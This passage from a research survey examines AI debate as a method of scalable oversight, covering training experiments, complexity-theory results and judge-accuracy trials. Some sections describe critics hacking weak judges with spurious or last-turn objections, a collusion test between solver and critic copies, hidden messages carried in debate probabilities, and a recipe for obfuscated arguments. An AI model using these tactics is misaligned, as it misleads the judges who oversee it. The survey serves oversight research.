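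In early experiments without a word limit, critiques grew longer until the critic won on almost every problem, even with the normal judge. A judge that rejects everything gives right and wrong solutions the same reward, so the solver has nothing to learn from. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this but left the critic too little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training would lead to judge hacking by default without some restriction on the players.

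In this kind of training, a model can learn persuasive tricks from fewer problems than it needs to learn mathematics. When the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems, the model trained on true answers earned much less reward on new problems, while the model trained by the judge earned only a little less. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, whereas mathematical skill is specific to the problem. Yue and Vance found something similar with factual questions, where a judge's doubts about a whole category carried over to new questions but its knowledge of single answers did not.

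In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to train the critic against a solver that did not change. The critic learned reasonably well when trained to classify solutions as right or wrong, even on new problems, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. So the copy could learn to recognise many of the solver's mistakes, which weakens the objection that a copy must share all the solver's blind spots. However, it needed outside labels to learn this.

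### Could the two copies cooperate?

The reward is meant to remove any benefit from a deal in which the critic overlooks the solver's errors, even when both roles use the same weights. Suppose a solution contains an error. If the critic points it out, the solver gets 0.2 and the critic 0.8. If the critic keeps quiet, the solver gets 0.9 and the critic 0.1. Apart from penalties for exceeding the word limit, the two rewards always add up to 1, so the critic loses whatever the solver gains from silence, and there is no extra reward for them to share. Both roles can gain by avoiding the penalties, but that gives neither a reason to hide an error.

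Because the same model plays both roles, its two rewards always average one half, and the model as a whole gains nothing from competing. The pressure to compete comes from training each role on its own reward. For some of the solutions, the model writes several critiques of the same text, and training favours those that win more of the judge's verdicts. If only one critique exposes an error, that critique becomes more likely.

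Rewarding a critic for revealing errors can break up a silent agreement between copies only if the critic sometimes mentions those errors, because training cannot reward a critique that never appears in its samples. A shared blind spot has the same effect as an agreement to stay silent that neither copy ever breaks, though neither copy intends it. Opposed rewards remove the motive to cooperate, but they cannot reinforce an objection that neither copy ever produces.

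Kenton and colleagues ran a mild test of deliberate collusion, telling the solver to give wrong answers and the critic to defend wrong answers and attack right ones. At first both partly obeyed, and the critic sometimes accepted solutions with obvious errors. After training with the weakened judge, the solver's accuracy peaked at about the same level as in ordinary debate training, but the critic kept inventing flaws and the judge was less reliable than usual. The training incentives overrode an instruction in the prompt, but a model with a hidden aim acquired in earlier training might be harder to correct. The researchers leave that case to future work.

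### Whether the critic has to learn

The solver may benefit from having its work criticised even if the critic doesn't improve. Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate training, tested this in 2026 without training any models. The group had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and had a weaker model score every pair. They could then imitate a trained solver by selecting the solution with the best score from a random handful, and imitate a trained critic by selecting the critique that lowered the solution's score the most. The problems came from programming contests, visual puzzles and formal proofs in Lean.

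On the programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge scored highly lowered accuracy, a sign of judge hacking. Adding an ordinary critique reversed the drop. Using the most damaging of ten critiques instead made no detectable difference to the solver's accuracy on any of the three kinds of problem. Letting the solver reply helped on programs and puzzles but hurt on Lean proofs. In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's score over many critiques helped a lot, while choosing the harshest critique added little except on programming problems where the solver replied.

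One of the examples shows that a critique can help the judge even when it contains an error. The problem asks how many steps, on average, a walker moving at random along the branches of a tree takes to visit every point. In the simplest case, the walker starts in the middle of three points in a row. Its first step takes it to one end, and reaching the other end takes four more steps on average, so the correct answer is five. The solver's formula gives six. In a weak critique, the critic also calculated six and found no error in this case, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. In a strong critique, the critic calculated four and declared the formula wrong, and the judge put the chance at zero. The judge was right to reject the formula, but the calculation in the strong critique was also wrong.

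Kenton and colleagues got the opposite result in preliminary experiments where the critic's weights were fixed. Training a solver against such a critic worked no better than training it without one, and sometimes worse. They conclude that the solver and critic have to train together.

The two results may both be right. Selecting the best of 20 solutions applies light pressure and can only pick solutions that the model already writes. Over a long training run, the model can learn to use a trick that works against a particular critic on every problem. A fixed critic might cope with selection but fail against training, whereas a critic that keeps learning has a chance to adapt. The studies also differ in other ways. Arcadia Alignment's debaters wrote without private reasoning, its judge replied with a single word, and its main analysis used only 28 problems, too few to rule out a small benefit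 from a better critic. Kenton and colleagues used mathematics problems and give few details about their fixed critics.

A third experiment, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, falls between these results. It also trained one model as both solver and critic on mathematics, with a weaker judge. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. In longer debates, the critic first agreed that a solution looked right, then called it wrong in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

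A solver can improve under such a judge because training compares several solutions to the same problem, so the right ones only need to score better than the wrong ones. If the judge accepts 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones, right solutions still receive four times as much reward on average. Arcadia Alignment makes the same point about imperfect judges in general. The solver keeps improving only while the critic's tricks work less well against right solutions than against wrong ones.

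Kenton and colleagues note that the other team's problems were easier. The model could already solve most of them and tell right solutions from wrong ones, and they think this is why the team limited the model's private reasoning. The easier problems may also have caused the judge hacking, though Kenton and colleagues do not say so, since a critic with few real errors to find has little to gain from honest objections. Kenton and colleagues' word limit may also explain part of the difference, since their critic dominated the game without one.

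None of these experiments separates the effect of the critic's reward from the effect of its independence. An experiment that did so would train the same solver in four separate runs, with the same judge but a different critic in each. Two critics would be copies of the solver, and two would be models from another developer. In each pair, one critic would be rewarded for getting solutions rejected and the other for assessing them accurately, which would require some labelled problems. All four critics would have to keep learning, with the same word limit, learning rate and amount of computation. Two further runs, one with a fixed critic and one with no critic, would show how much the critic's learning contributes.

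The problems should fall into two groups: those where the solver's answers vary before training and some are right, and those where it gives the same wrong answer almost every time. If a copy with an opposed reward improves accuracy only in the first group, the reward makes the copy search more thoroughly for errors but does not help it find those it shares with the solver. If the copy also improves accuracy in the second group, where a critic from another developer should have the advantage, independence would matter less than the measurements of shared errors suggest.

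## What one prover can prove to a weak judge, and what a second adds

The outcome of a training experiment depends partly on how good the models are. Complexity theorists remove this factor by imagining provers, who have unlimited ability and try to convince a judge. They ask what the judge could learn from the provers if it had little time and trusted no one. In this setting, how much a second prover adds depends on what the judge may ask and on whether every step of the argument is ordinary computation.

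### From a lone judge to two opposed provers

Theorists sort yes-or-no questions by the time or memory it takes to answer them or to check an answer. A quantity is polynomial if it grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length *n*, such as *n*³, and exponential if it grows like 2ⁿ. Four classes matter here:

- P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, such as whether a given number is prime.
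- NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a written proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. An example is whether three colours are enough to give all neighbouring countries on a map different colours. The colouring itself is the proof.
- PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- NEXP is like NP, except that the proof may be exponentially long and checking it may take exponential time.

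Each class contains the ones before it. Most researchers believe each is also strictly larger than the one before, but they have proved this only for classes that are far apart, such as NP and NEXP.

A judge who works alone in polynomial time can answer the questions in P. With a written proof from a prover, the judge can also confirm any correct "yes" answer to a question in NP. This prover needs no opponent, because a false proof fails the check whoever wrote it.

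Many questions seem to have no short proof. Suppose a prover claims that White can force a win in a game of 40 moves, with ten options at each move. A written proof would have to give White's answer to each of the 10²⁰ possible sequences of Black's 20 moves. Two provers can instead play the game, one as White and the other as Black, and the judge only has to check who wins. If both play perfectly, White wins exactly when the claim is true.

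A debate is a game of this kind, with arguments as moves. Irving, Christiano and Amodei used the correspondence in their 2018 proposal to show that a polynomial-time judge can settle any question in PSPACE by debate if both sides play perfectly.

### One prover and random questions

A single prover can get just as far if the judge tosses coins. Without randomness, the prover could work out every question in advance and write down the answers, so the exchange would be only a written proof and reach no further than NP. Freivalds' test for matrix products showed how much a few random choices can add. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that one untrusted prover can convince a judge of the right answer to any question in PSPACE. Theorists write this as IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for interactive proof.

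Shamir's proof turns logic into arithmetic. True becomes 1, false becomes 0, "*A* and *B*" becomes *A* × *B*, and "not *A*" becomes 1 − *A*. A question about many cases then becomes a question about a large sum, and the judge can test a claimed sum with the sum-check protocol.

For example, let *g*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + 2*y* + 3*xy*. A prover claims to know the sum of *g* over the four inputs where *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. The values are 0, 1, 2 and 6, so the right answer is 9. Everyone calculates modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 101. With an honest prover, the exchange goes like this:

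1. The prover claims that the sum is 9.
2. The prover adds up over *y* only and sends the result as a formula in *x*. This is *g*(*x*, 0) + *g*(*x*, 1) = 5*x* + 2.
3. The judge tries *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 in the formula and gets 2 + 7 = 9, which matches the claim.
4. The judge picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 10, and the formula gives 52. The prover now has to show that *g*(10, 0) + *g*(10, 1) = 52.
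5. The prover sends *g*(10, *y*) = 32*y* + 10. The judge confirms that 10 + 42 = 52, picks another random number, say 4, and gets 138, which is 37 modulo 101.
6. The judge calculates *g*(10, 4) directly, also gets 37, and accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 10. The judge would reject 5*x* + 2 at once, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 9. The prover has to send a different line whose values add up to 10, such as 4*x* + 3. Two different lines agree at no more than one of the 101 possible values of *x*, and these two agree only at *x* = 1. If the judge picks any other number, the prover still has a false claim to defend. At *x* = 10, for example, the false line gives 43 instead of 52. The prover gets one more chance of at most 1 in 101 in the next round, so the judge accepts the false sum with a probability of at most about 2%.

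A judge could add four numbers without help, but with 100 variables the sum has about 10³⁰ terms. The judge can check a claimed total in 100 rounds, with one direct calculation of *g*. If *g* is linear in each variable and the prover and judge work modulo a prime near 10¹⁸, the judge accepts a false total with probability at most about 1 in 10¹⁶.

As in Freivalds' test, the judge's random choices take the place of a hostile questioner. A prover who knew in advance that the first number would be 1 could trick the judge into accepting the line 4*x* + 3.

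### Two allies kept apart

In 1988 Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Avi Wigderson proposed questioning two provers who want the same verdict but cannot communicate once the questions begin. Suppose the provers claim that three colours are enough to colour a map with 100 borders so that no neighbouring countries match. The judge picks a border at random and asks one prover for the colours of the countries on either side, then asks the other prover for the colour of one of those countries, also picked at random. The judge rejects the claim if the first prover gives both countries the same colour or if the provers disagree.

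If the claim is false, every colouring of the map has at least one border with the same colour on both sides. The prover who hears about only one country doesn't know which border the judge picked, so their answers amount to a fixed colouring. The judge has at least a 1% chance of picking a border where that colouring fails. To hide the clash, the other prover must then give at least one of the two countries a different colour, and there is at least a 50% chance that the judge asked the first prover about that country. The judge therefore has at least a 0.5% chance of catching the lie in each round, and less than a 1% chance of missing it in all of 1,000 rounds. A single prover who heard both questions could avoid a clash by choosing new colours for every border.

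A judge could read the whole colouring of a map this small. Isolation matters more if the map is exponentially large, but a randomly chosen border would almost never be the one with the error. László Babai, Fortnow and Lund solved this problem in 1991 by using polynomials to make a single error show up almost everywhere. They proved that two isolated allies can convince a polynomial-time judge of any true "yes" answer to a problem in NEXP, a result known as MIP = NEXP.

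A judge can isolate debaters too. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe a rule called cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of that debater. The opponent may later question the copy, which does not know how the debate has gone since. Suppose a debater says a bridge can carry heavy lorries, and later wants "heavy" to mean 10 tonnes or 40, whichever suits their case. The saved copy has to name a figure without knowing which one will help. With this rule, debate between provers of unlimited ability also reaches NEXP. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues credit the idea to a conversation with Chelsea Voss.

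| Who argues before the judge | Questions the judge can settle |
|---|---|
| Nobody | P |
| One prover with a written proof | NP |
| One prover who answers random questions | PSPACE |
| Two opposed provers | PSPACE |
| Two allied provers kept apart | NEXP |
| Two opposed provers with cross-examination | NEXP |

A judge who asks random questions can therefore do without an opponent, and a judge who questions two cooperating provers separately can verify at least as much as one who hears two opposing provers debate. This counts against the view that a judge needs opposition in principle. It gives less support to a reasoner who checks a claim by asking whatever questions come to mind, because the guarantees require questions that the prover cannot foresee.

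### Steps that rest on human judgment

In the sum-check protocol, the judge must calculate *g* at points such as *x* = 10, although the original question was only about 0 and 1. This is easy if *g* is a formula. But suppose one step is to ask a person whether a contract clause is fair, with *x* = 1 if the customer is a business and *x* = 0 if not. The person can answer in both cases, but no question corresponds to *x* = 10.

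Theorists treat the person as an oracle, a source of answers that everyone can query but nobody can inspect. A result relativises if it still holds when the judge and the provers can all query the same oracle. Neither IP = PSPACE nor MIP = NEXP relativises. Debate does, because the provers can play the same game and the judge only has to ask the oracle an ordinary question at the end. According to Chen, Kalai and Xi's *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team holds that an interactive proof must relativise to be relevant to AI safety.

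An opponent can reduce how much the judge has to check. Suppose an answer rests on 1,024 human judgments, all of which have to be favourable, and the prover has misreported one. An opponent who knows which one can point to it, and the judge settles the matter by asking the human once. Without an opponent, a judge who checks 100 of the judgments at random finds the false one only 9.8% of the time, and would need 973 checks for a 95% chance of finding it.

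Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this saving in *Debate is efficient with your time*. They describe a computation as a circuit, a network of simple logical operations called gates. One debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other either accepts or points to a gate whose output does not follow from its two inputs. The judge reads the pointer, the output and the two inputs. For a circuit with *s* gates, these total log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or 13 bits for 1,024 gates.

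The judge cannot do much better. If the judge reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on the ones before, the verdict can depend on at most 2^ℓ different bits. If the right answer depends on 1,024 inputs, the judge has to read at least 10 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show that a number of bits proportional to log *n* is enough for everything that debate can efficiently decide. All of this assumes that an honest opponent can find the faulty gate, however hard it is to find.

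### Spot checks on a lone prover

A single prover cannot fully replace an opponent when a computation uses an oracle. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no single-prover protocol lets a fast judge verify every such computation. Intuitively, as Chen and colleagues explain, if a computation queries a random oracle many times and the result depends on every answer, the judge has to check them all. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız state in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) that the impossibility holds even if cheating provers have limited computing power.

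Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only *ε*-robust computations, whose output stays the same whenever at most a fraction *ε* of the oracle's answers are wrong. If *ε* is 5%, a prover who wants to change the result has to misreport more than 5% of those answers, and 60 random checks catch such a prover about 95% of the time.

The prover must not be able to change the other judgments after seeing which ones the judge will check. The judge also has to know that the reported judgments really lead to the claimed result. One of the protocols in *How to Avoid Debate* deals with both problems:

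1. The prover runs the whole computation and lists every question to the oracle with its answer.
2. The prover sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list. Swapping an entry afterwards without being caught would require breaking the cryptography.
3. The prover gives a short interactive proof that a list with this fingerprint leads to the claimed result.
4. The judge picks 2/*ε* entries at random, and the prover reveals them.
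5. The judge puts the same questions to the oracle and rejects the claim if any answer differs.

With *ε* at 5%, the judge checks 40 entries, and a list with too many false entries passes at most about 13% of the time. Running the protocol again reduces that chance. The number of checks depends only on *ε*, so it is the same for a thousand judgments as for a billion.

Their four main theorems make different assumptions. In the table, *σ* means that the judge accepts a false claim with probability at most 2^−*σ*.

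| What the theorem assumes | Provers it protects against | Oracle queries by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| A robust computation where no question depends on an earlier answer | All | About *σ*/*ε* |
| A robust computation with *d* levels of questions, where later levels may depend on earlier answers | All | About *σd*/*ε* |
| A robust computation with any such dependence | Those limited to polynomial time | 2/*ε*, with an error of at most 1/2 per run |
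| An oracle that is a low-degree polynomial, with no need for robustness | Those limited to polynomial time | 1 |

The last two rows also rely on standard cryptographic assumptions. The single query in the last row works much like the sum-check protocol, since a false list of answers would differ from the true one at almost every random point. The oracle therefore has to answer at points like *x* = 10. A database can be extended to such points if someone trustworthy calculates the extra values from its contents, but a person's answers cannot be extended this way.

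The case for spot checks on human judgment therefore depends on robustness. Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption, because people make mistakes and a result that a few mistakes could overturn would mean little. They suggest that redundancy can make many tasks robust, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

Redundancy protects against scattered mistakes but not against a few well-placed lies. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if all 1,024 clauses are, and the computation asks three people about each clause. Two false answers about the same clause, out of 3,072 answers, can still change the result. The judge would then need more random checks than there are answers. *How to Avoid Debate* opens with a contract like this, in which every passage has to be right. Spot checks would suit it only under a looser standard, such as accepting the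 contract if most of its passages are acceptable.

### Judges who make mistakes

These theorems treat the oracle's answers as correct by definition. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study a single prover whose judge is a person who may carry out a check wrongly. In one example, an organiser wants to know whether a conference schedule has any conflicts. If the schedule must meet *J* requirements and breaks at least one, a random check exposes a violation with probability at least 1/*J*, however the model answers.

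More checks catch more false claims, but each one also adds a chance of rejecting a true claim. Suppose a person wrongly fails a correct entry 1% of the time, and one failure is enough for rejection. A true claim then passes all 60 of 60 checks only 55% of the time. The judge could tolerate a failure or two, but would then need even more checks to catch false claims. Zhang and colleagues derive how many checks keep both kinds of error below chosen limits, and show that in some cases no number works. They also find conditions under which several small checks meet both limits but a single large check with the same total effort does not.

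An opponent reduces the number of checks to one, which gives the judge fewer chances to make an accidental mistake, but the opponent also chooses that check. If the judge is wrong about one of 1,024 judgments, 60 random checks include it about 6% of the time, whereas an opponent who knows the judge's weaknesses can point to it every time. An opponent is therefore riskier than random checks when the judge makes rare but predictable errors, though safer against a prover's rare lies. According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a developer who relies on debate has to assume that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough on the questions people actually judge.

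Chiesa and colleagues propose a method that needs neither an opponent nor robustness. Whoever supplies the judgments signs each one digitally, so the prover cannot forge them. The prover can then quickly show a judge that the signed judgments lead to the claimed result. This works for any computation with an oracle, but the judge has to trust the signer, and the signer has to answer every question in the computation. The method therefore suits a laboratory that signs its test results better than a developer trying to reduce the amount of human judgment.

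### Flaws that neither debater can find

Debate's theoretical advantage depends on an opponent who can locate the error. Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges on physics questions, and found that a dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal flaw that was very hard to find. They call this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step contains the error.

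RSA-2048 illustrates the problem. It is a 617-digit number, the product of two primes that nobody is known to have found. An honest debater can show with a standard test that the number is not prime. The dishonest debater says it is prime and offers two claims: it has no prime factor below some number *X*, and none above *X*. At least one claim must be false, but the honest debater cannot tell which. Anyone who could tell for every *X* could find the factors in about a thousand steps by repeatedly narrowing the range. The dishonest debater can likewise say that the honest proof must contain a mistake somewhere.

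A judge might reasonably learn to distrust this particular argument, since testing whether a number is prime is known to be much easier than finding its factors. Barnes and Christiano think that many obfuscated arguments are harder to recognise. They give a recipe for making them:

1. Start with an answer to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Choose a related sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong.
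3. Make sure that the sub-claim would help to support the answer, and that an honest debater might plausibly have made it.
4. Argue that the sub-claim is true and that the answer follows from it.
5. Repeat.

The debater ends up either defending a true claim or having many useful false claims to build on, and doesn't need to know which ones are false.

An honest debate and a dishonest one look much the same to the judge. In both, one side says that a long argument is probably sound, and the other says that it probably contains a mistake. Every step the judge checks in the honest debate is correct, but so is almost every step in the dishonest one. If one of 1,024 steps is false and the opponent has to guess which one, a single challenge finds it about 0.1% of the time.

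This can happen without dishonesty. Simpson, for example, was in this position with Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem. Experts often believe a conclusion for reasons that have little to do with the steps of the argument being examined, so knowing that the conclusion is false may not help them find the bad step.

Barnes and Christiano say they could make obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. They built these examples themselves, so the examples show that people can produce such arguments but not how often a trained model would.

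Barnes and Christiano conclude that if debaters can work only in polynomial time, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions in MA, a class like NP except that the judge may use randomness when checking the written proof. By this measure, a second debater limited to polynomial time lets the judge verify hardly anything more than one prover could establish with a written proof, though the second debater may still save the judge a lot of reading.

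### Debate when both sides have limits

In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge much less. The debaters argue about a computation that both can carry out step by step, such as a written procedure that includes some human judgments. An honest opponent can repeat the procedure and challenge the step where the other side departs from it. This prevents obfuscation only for questions that the debaters can answer by following such a procedure. It does not cover an expert who knows the answer for reasons that nobody can write out as manageable steps.

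Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, set out the version for human judgments that vary from one occasion to the next:

1. At each step, debater A states the probability that the next result is 1.
2. A and B each supply a random number, and the two together determine the result. Neither can control it alone.
3. B can stop the debate at any step and claim that A's probability is wrong.
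4. The judge then samples that judgment many times and rules for B if A's figure is too far off.
5. If B never objects, the judge accepts the final result.

The computation also has to be *K*-Lipschitz, meaning that if every probability shifts by at most *δ*, the probability of the final result shifts by at most *Kδ*. The number of samples in step 4 grows with *K*² but does not depend on the length of the computation. Even when *K* is 1, the protocol's constants require tens of millions of samples. These constants are meant to make a proof work rather than to guide practice, but they show how demanding it is for a judge to confirm a probability precisely.

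Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025. A prover divides a claim into sub-claims, and an estimator gives the probability that each one is true. The prover can then dispute an estimate, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. If the estimator knows only that an obfuscated argument contains a mistake somewhere, it can give every step a slightly lower probability without having to find the bad one.

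This requires stability, which *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* describes as the result not being sensitive to small changes in the input probabilities. An argument with many steps can lack it. Suppose a conclusion is true only if 1,024 independent steps are all true. If each step is 99.99% likely to be true, the conclusion is 90% likely. If each is 99.9% likely, the conclusion is only 36% likely. People can hardly tell 99.9% from 99.99% by judgment, so the debate cannot settle whether the conclusion is 90% or 36% likely.

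*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler protocol for the same class of stable problems. Alice divides her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. She loses if Bob shows that the claim is too sensitive to errors in the sub-claims. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim and the debate continues on that. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the remaining sub-claim.

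One of their examples is a claim that counts as true if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 are false. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and has about a 26% chance of catching her. If Alice says only 50 papers support the claim, one false paper is enough to overturn her argument, and a random pick may have only a 2% chance of finding it. Bob can then object that her argument is too sensitive.

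Li and colleagues measure sensitivity as *ρ*, which is about 4 for the 66 papers and 50 in the other case. In a debate of *d* rounds, each with sensitivity at most *ρ*, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/*ρ*^*d*. With *ρ* = 4 and five rounds, this is 1 in 1,024, so about 3,000 attempts are enough for a 95% chance of catching it. Dividing every claim into 99 sub-claims five times over would produce about 9.5 billion sub-claims.

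In the new protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Prover-estimator debate guarantees only that the estimator has some winning reply to each dishonest strategy, and that reply may depend on the strategy in a complicated way. Its guarantee also holds only on average over questions, whereas the new one holds for every question. Li and colleagues argue that the new guarantee makes stable training easier, but they haven't tested this on trained models. They also prove that any protocol that treats human judgment as an oracle needs on the order of *ρ*^*d* queries, so a protocol that needs fewer would have to assume something about how people judge.

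A long proof in which every step is necessary has the greatest possible sensitivity. It can convince a judge if a program checks the steps, but an honest Alice could not use it under this protocol if each step rests on human judgment. She would have to find an argument with some redundancy, such as several independent lines of evidence.

When the opponent's ability is limited, debate therefore needs nearly the same condition as a lone prover. Li and colleagues show that the robustness Chen and colleagues assume implies low sensitivity, though the two protocols do not otherwise cover the same problems. The Chen protocol requires everyone to agree on the whole computation at the start, while in the other, Alice can choose her sub-claims as she goes.

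Bob's guaranteed strategy also resembles a spot check. He only needs to know how likely he should be to pick each sub-claim, not where the error is. It seems that a neutral program could make the same random picks, so this part of the guarantee depends little on Bob wanting to win. A motivated opponent helps by doing better than random when it knows where the error is, and by doing the searching the judge would otherwise have to do.

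### Correct verdicts with side effects

Even if debate always produces the right verdict, the winner may have several honest ways to reach it. Suppose the question is whether a company's accounts add up, and they contain a dozen errors. A debater could use any of these errors to prove that the accounts don't add up, and might choose the ones that make a particular manager look careless. The verdict would be correct and every statement true, but the judge would form an impression of the manager that nobody had tested.

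Holland and colleagues formalize this in doubly-efficient debate. Debater A's probabilities only have to be accurate to within a small tolerance, so A can adjust each one slightly up or down to reveal something about a question that is not under debate. Each probability carries very little information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds while A's chance of winning hardly changes. They calculate how much information the transcript could carry, not whether a human judge would notice it or be misled by it.

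Bob has little reason to object, because he wins only if a figure is outside the tolerance. Holland and colleagues therefore have the opponent also check for small deviations that persist over many rounds. This leaves less room for hidden messages but gives the judge more work.

Confidential data raises a similar problem. A drug company may want to show that a molecule passes certain tests while keeping its structure secret, but a judge who orders a test has to say which molecule to test. Chiesa and colleagues prove that, for some computations with an oracle, no protocol can convince a judge without revealing enough to recover the secret or find a different one that would also pass. This holds both with one prover and in a debate where only the honest side knows the secret.

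## Whether a judge is more accurate with two opposed advocates than with one

The theorems about debate assume a judge who follows the rules and debaters who play well. Since 2022 researchers have also tried debates with real judges, who were ordinary people or language models weaker than the debaters, on questions with known answers. In the trials that follow, the experimenters told people or existing models to argue, without training them to debate, and compared how often the judge was right after a debate, after a consultancy with one advocate, and with no help.

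### Debates about a hidden text

Most early trials used QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long passages. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues showed people arguments for two competing answers, and later added a round of rebuttals. Neither version made the judges significantly more accurate. Julian Michael and colleagues did find a benefit in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), where skilled human debaters could quote from a passage that the judge could not read. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, which has only one advocate. According to Zhang and colleagues, many of the mistakes in the human consultancies happened because the advocate obscured the relevant evidence.

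Debate stopped helping judges when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. A year later, Akbir Khan and colleagues showed that debates between language models could help, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help, and model judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%.

The debaters in these successful trials had read a passage the judge had not. Suppose the question is why a character sold her house, and the passage mentions both a debt and a quarrel with a neighbour. A lone advocate for the quarrel will quote only the lines about the neighbour, but an opponent will quote the lines about the debt. If a program confirms that each quotation appears in the text, the debaters can omit evidence but cannot invent quotations. Milgrom and Roberts' model predicts that an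 opponent helps a naive judge in this situation. So the judge may do better simply because they see more of the evidence, without getting better at assessing difficult arguments.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether the benefit survives when nothing is hidden. They used nine sets of questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and four models as judges, one of them Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Debate beat consultancy on every set. It was less impressive against a judge who simply answered the question:

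- When the debaters could quote a hidden article, all but the weakest judge did better with a debate than without help. Every judge did better still by reading the article itself.
- On text questions with nothing hidden, such as mathematics and logic, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate and Gemini 1.0 Pro did not gain significantly. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did better alone, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which knew as much as the debaters.

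Three rounds of argument helped no more than one. Asking the judges to reason step by step before the verdict either made no difference or made them less accurate, possibly because they then paid less attention to the debaters' better reasoning.

Debate can therefore help a judge who lacks the time or permission to read some of the evidence. This is useful because a person may well have to judge claims about a computer program too long to read. It is less clear that debate helps a judge who can see all the evidence but lacks the skill to assess it.

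### An advocate who has to argue for the wrong answer

Even the comparison with consultancy makes debate look better than it is. In most of these trials, the experimenters assign the lone advocate the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the advocate is right only 50% of the time. Advocates who could choose which answer to defend would usually be right much more often. In the 2024 trials, Gemini 1.5 Pro's own answers were right on 88% of the questions with an article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of those with images, and a judge who always believed it would have been right just as often.

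In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge claims, for example that cloth masks block less than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued from scientific sources over three rounds, and the judges could ask questions. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with one advocate who was assigned a side.

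The average for consultancy hides a large difference. Judges ended up right 84% of the time when the advocate was right, but only 37% of the time when it was wrong. A wrong advocate talked about half of the judges who had started with the right answer out of it. If the advocate is right with probability *q*, and judges respond to it in the same way, their accuracy will be

84% × *q* + 37% × (1 − *q*).

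This reaches debate's 70.1% when *q* is about 0.7. With an advocate who was right 90% of the time, the judges would be right about 79% of the time. This estimate is probably too high, because a model that chooses its own side makes its mistakes on the harder questions, where a judge is less likely to notice them. Even so, debate's ten-point advantage in this experiment depends on how often the experimenters made the lone advocate argue for a false answer.

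Open consultancy removes this handicap by letting the advocate choose which answer to defend. Fabien Roger, who proposed it in 2024, also wanted to train the advocate to convince the judge, which would make open consultancy harder for debate to beat. Kenton and colleagues left out this training and compared open consultancy with open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it chose and an opponent has to defend the other.

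Judges in the open consultancies mostly agreed with the advocate, whether it was right or wrong. In the open debates they rejected many more of the wrong answers but also some of the right ones. When the judges couldn't see the article a question was about, they were more accurate overall in open consultancy than in open debate. On the other questions, the best judge was about equally accurate in both, and weaker judges were more accurate in open consultancy.

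A judge can be about equally accurate in a consultancy and a debate but accept far more wrong answers in the consultancy. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 84 right, and a judge in a consultancy accepts 95% of its answers regardless of quality. The judge gives about 81 correct verdicts and accepts about 15 wrong answers. Suppose that in a debate the judge accepts 85% of the right answers and half of the wrong ones. The judge then gives about 79 correct verdicts but accepts only 8 wrong answers. A developer who uses the verdicts as training rewards should prefer the debate, because the consultancy rewards nearly all of the model's mistakes. Someone who only wants the best answer should probably just trust the model, which is right more often than the judge in either setup.

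People find it hard to do better than simply accepting an AI system's answers. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people answered questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could consult an AI system that they knew was usually but not always right. Its direct answer was right on three of each person's four questions. After questioning it, participants were right 71% of the time, compared with the 75% they would have scored by always accepting its answer.

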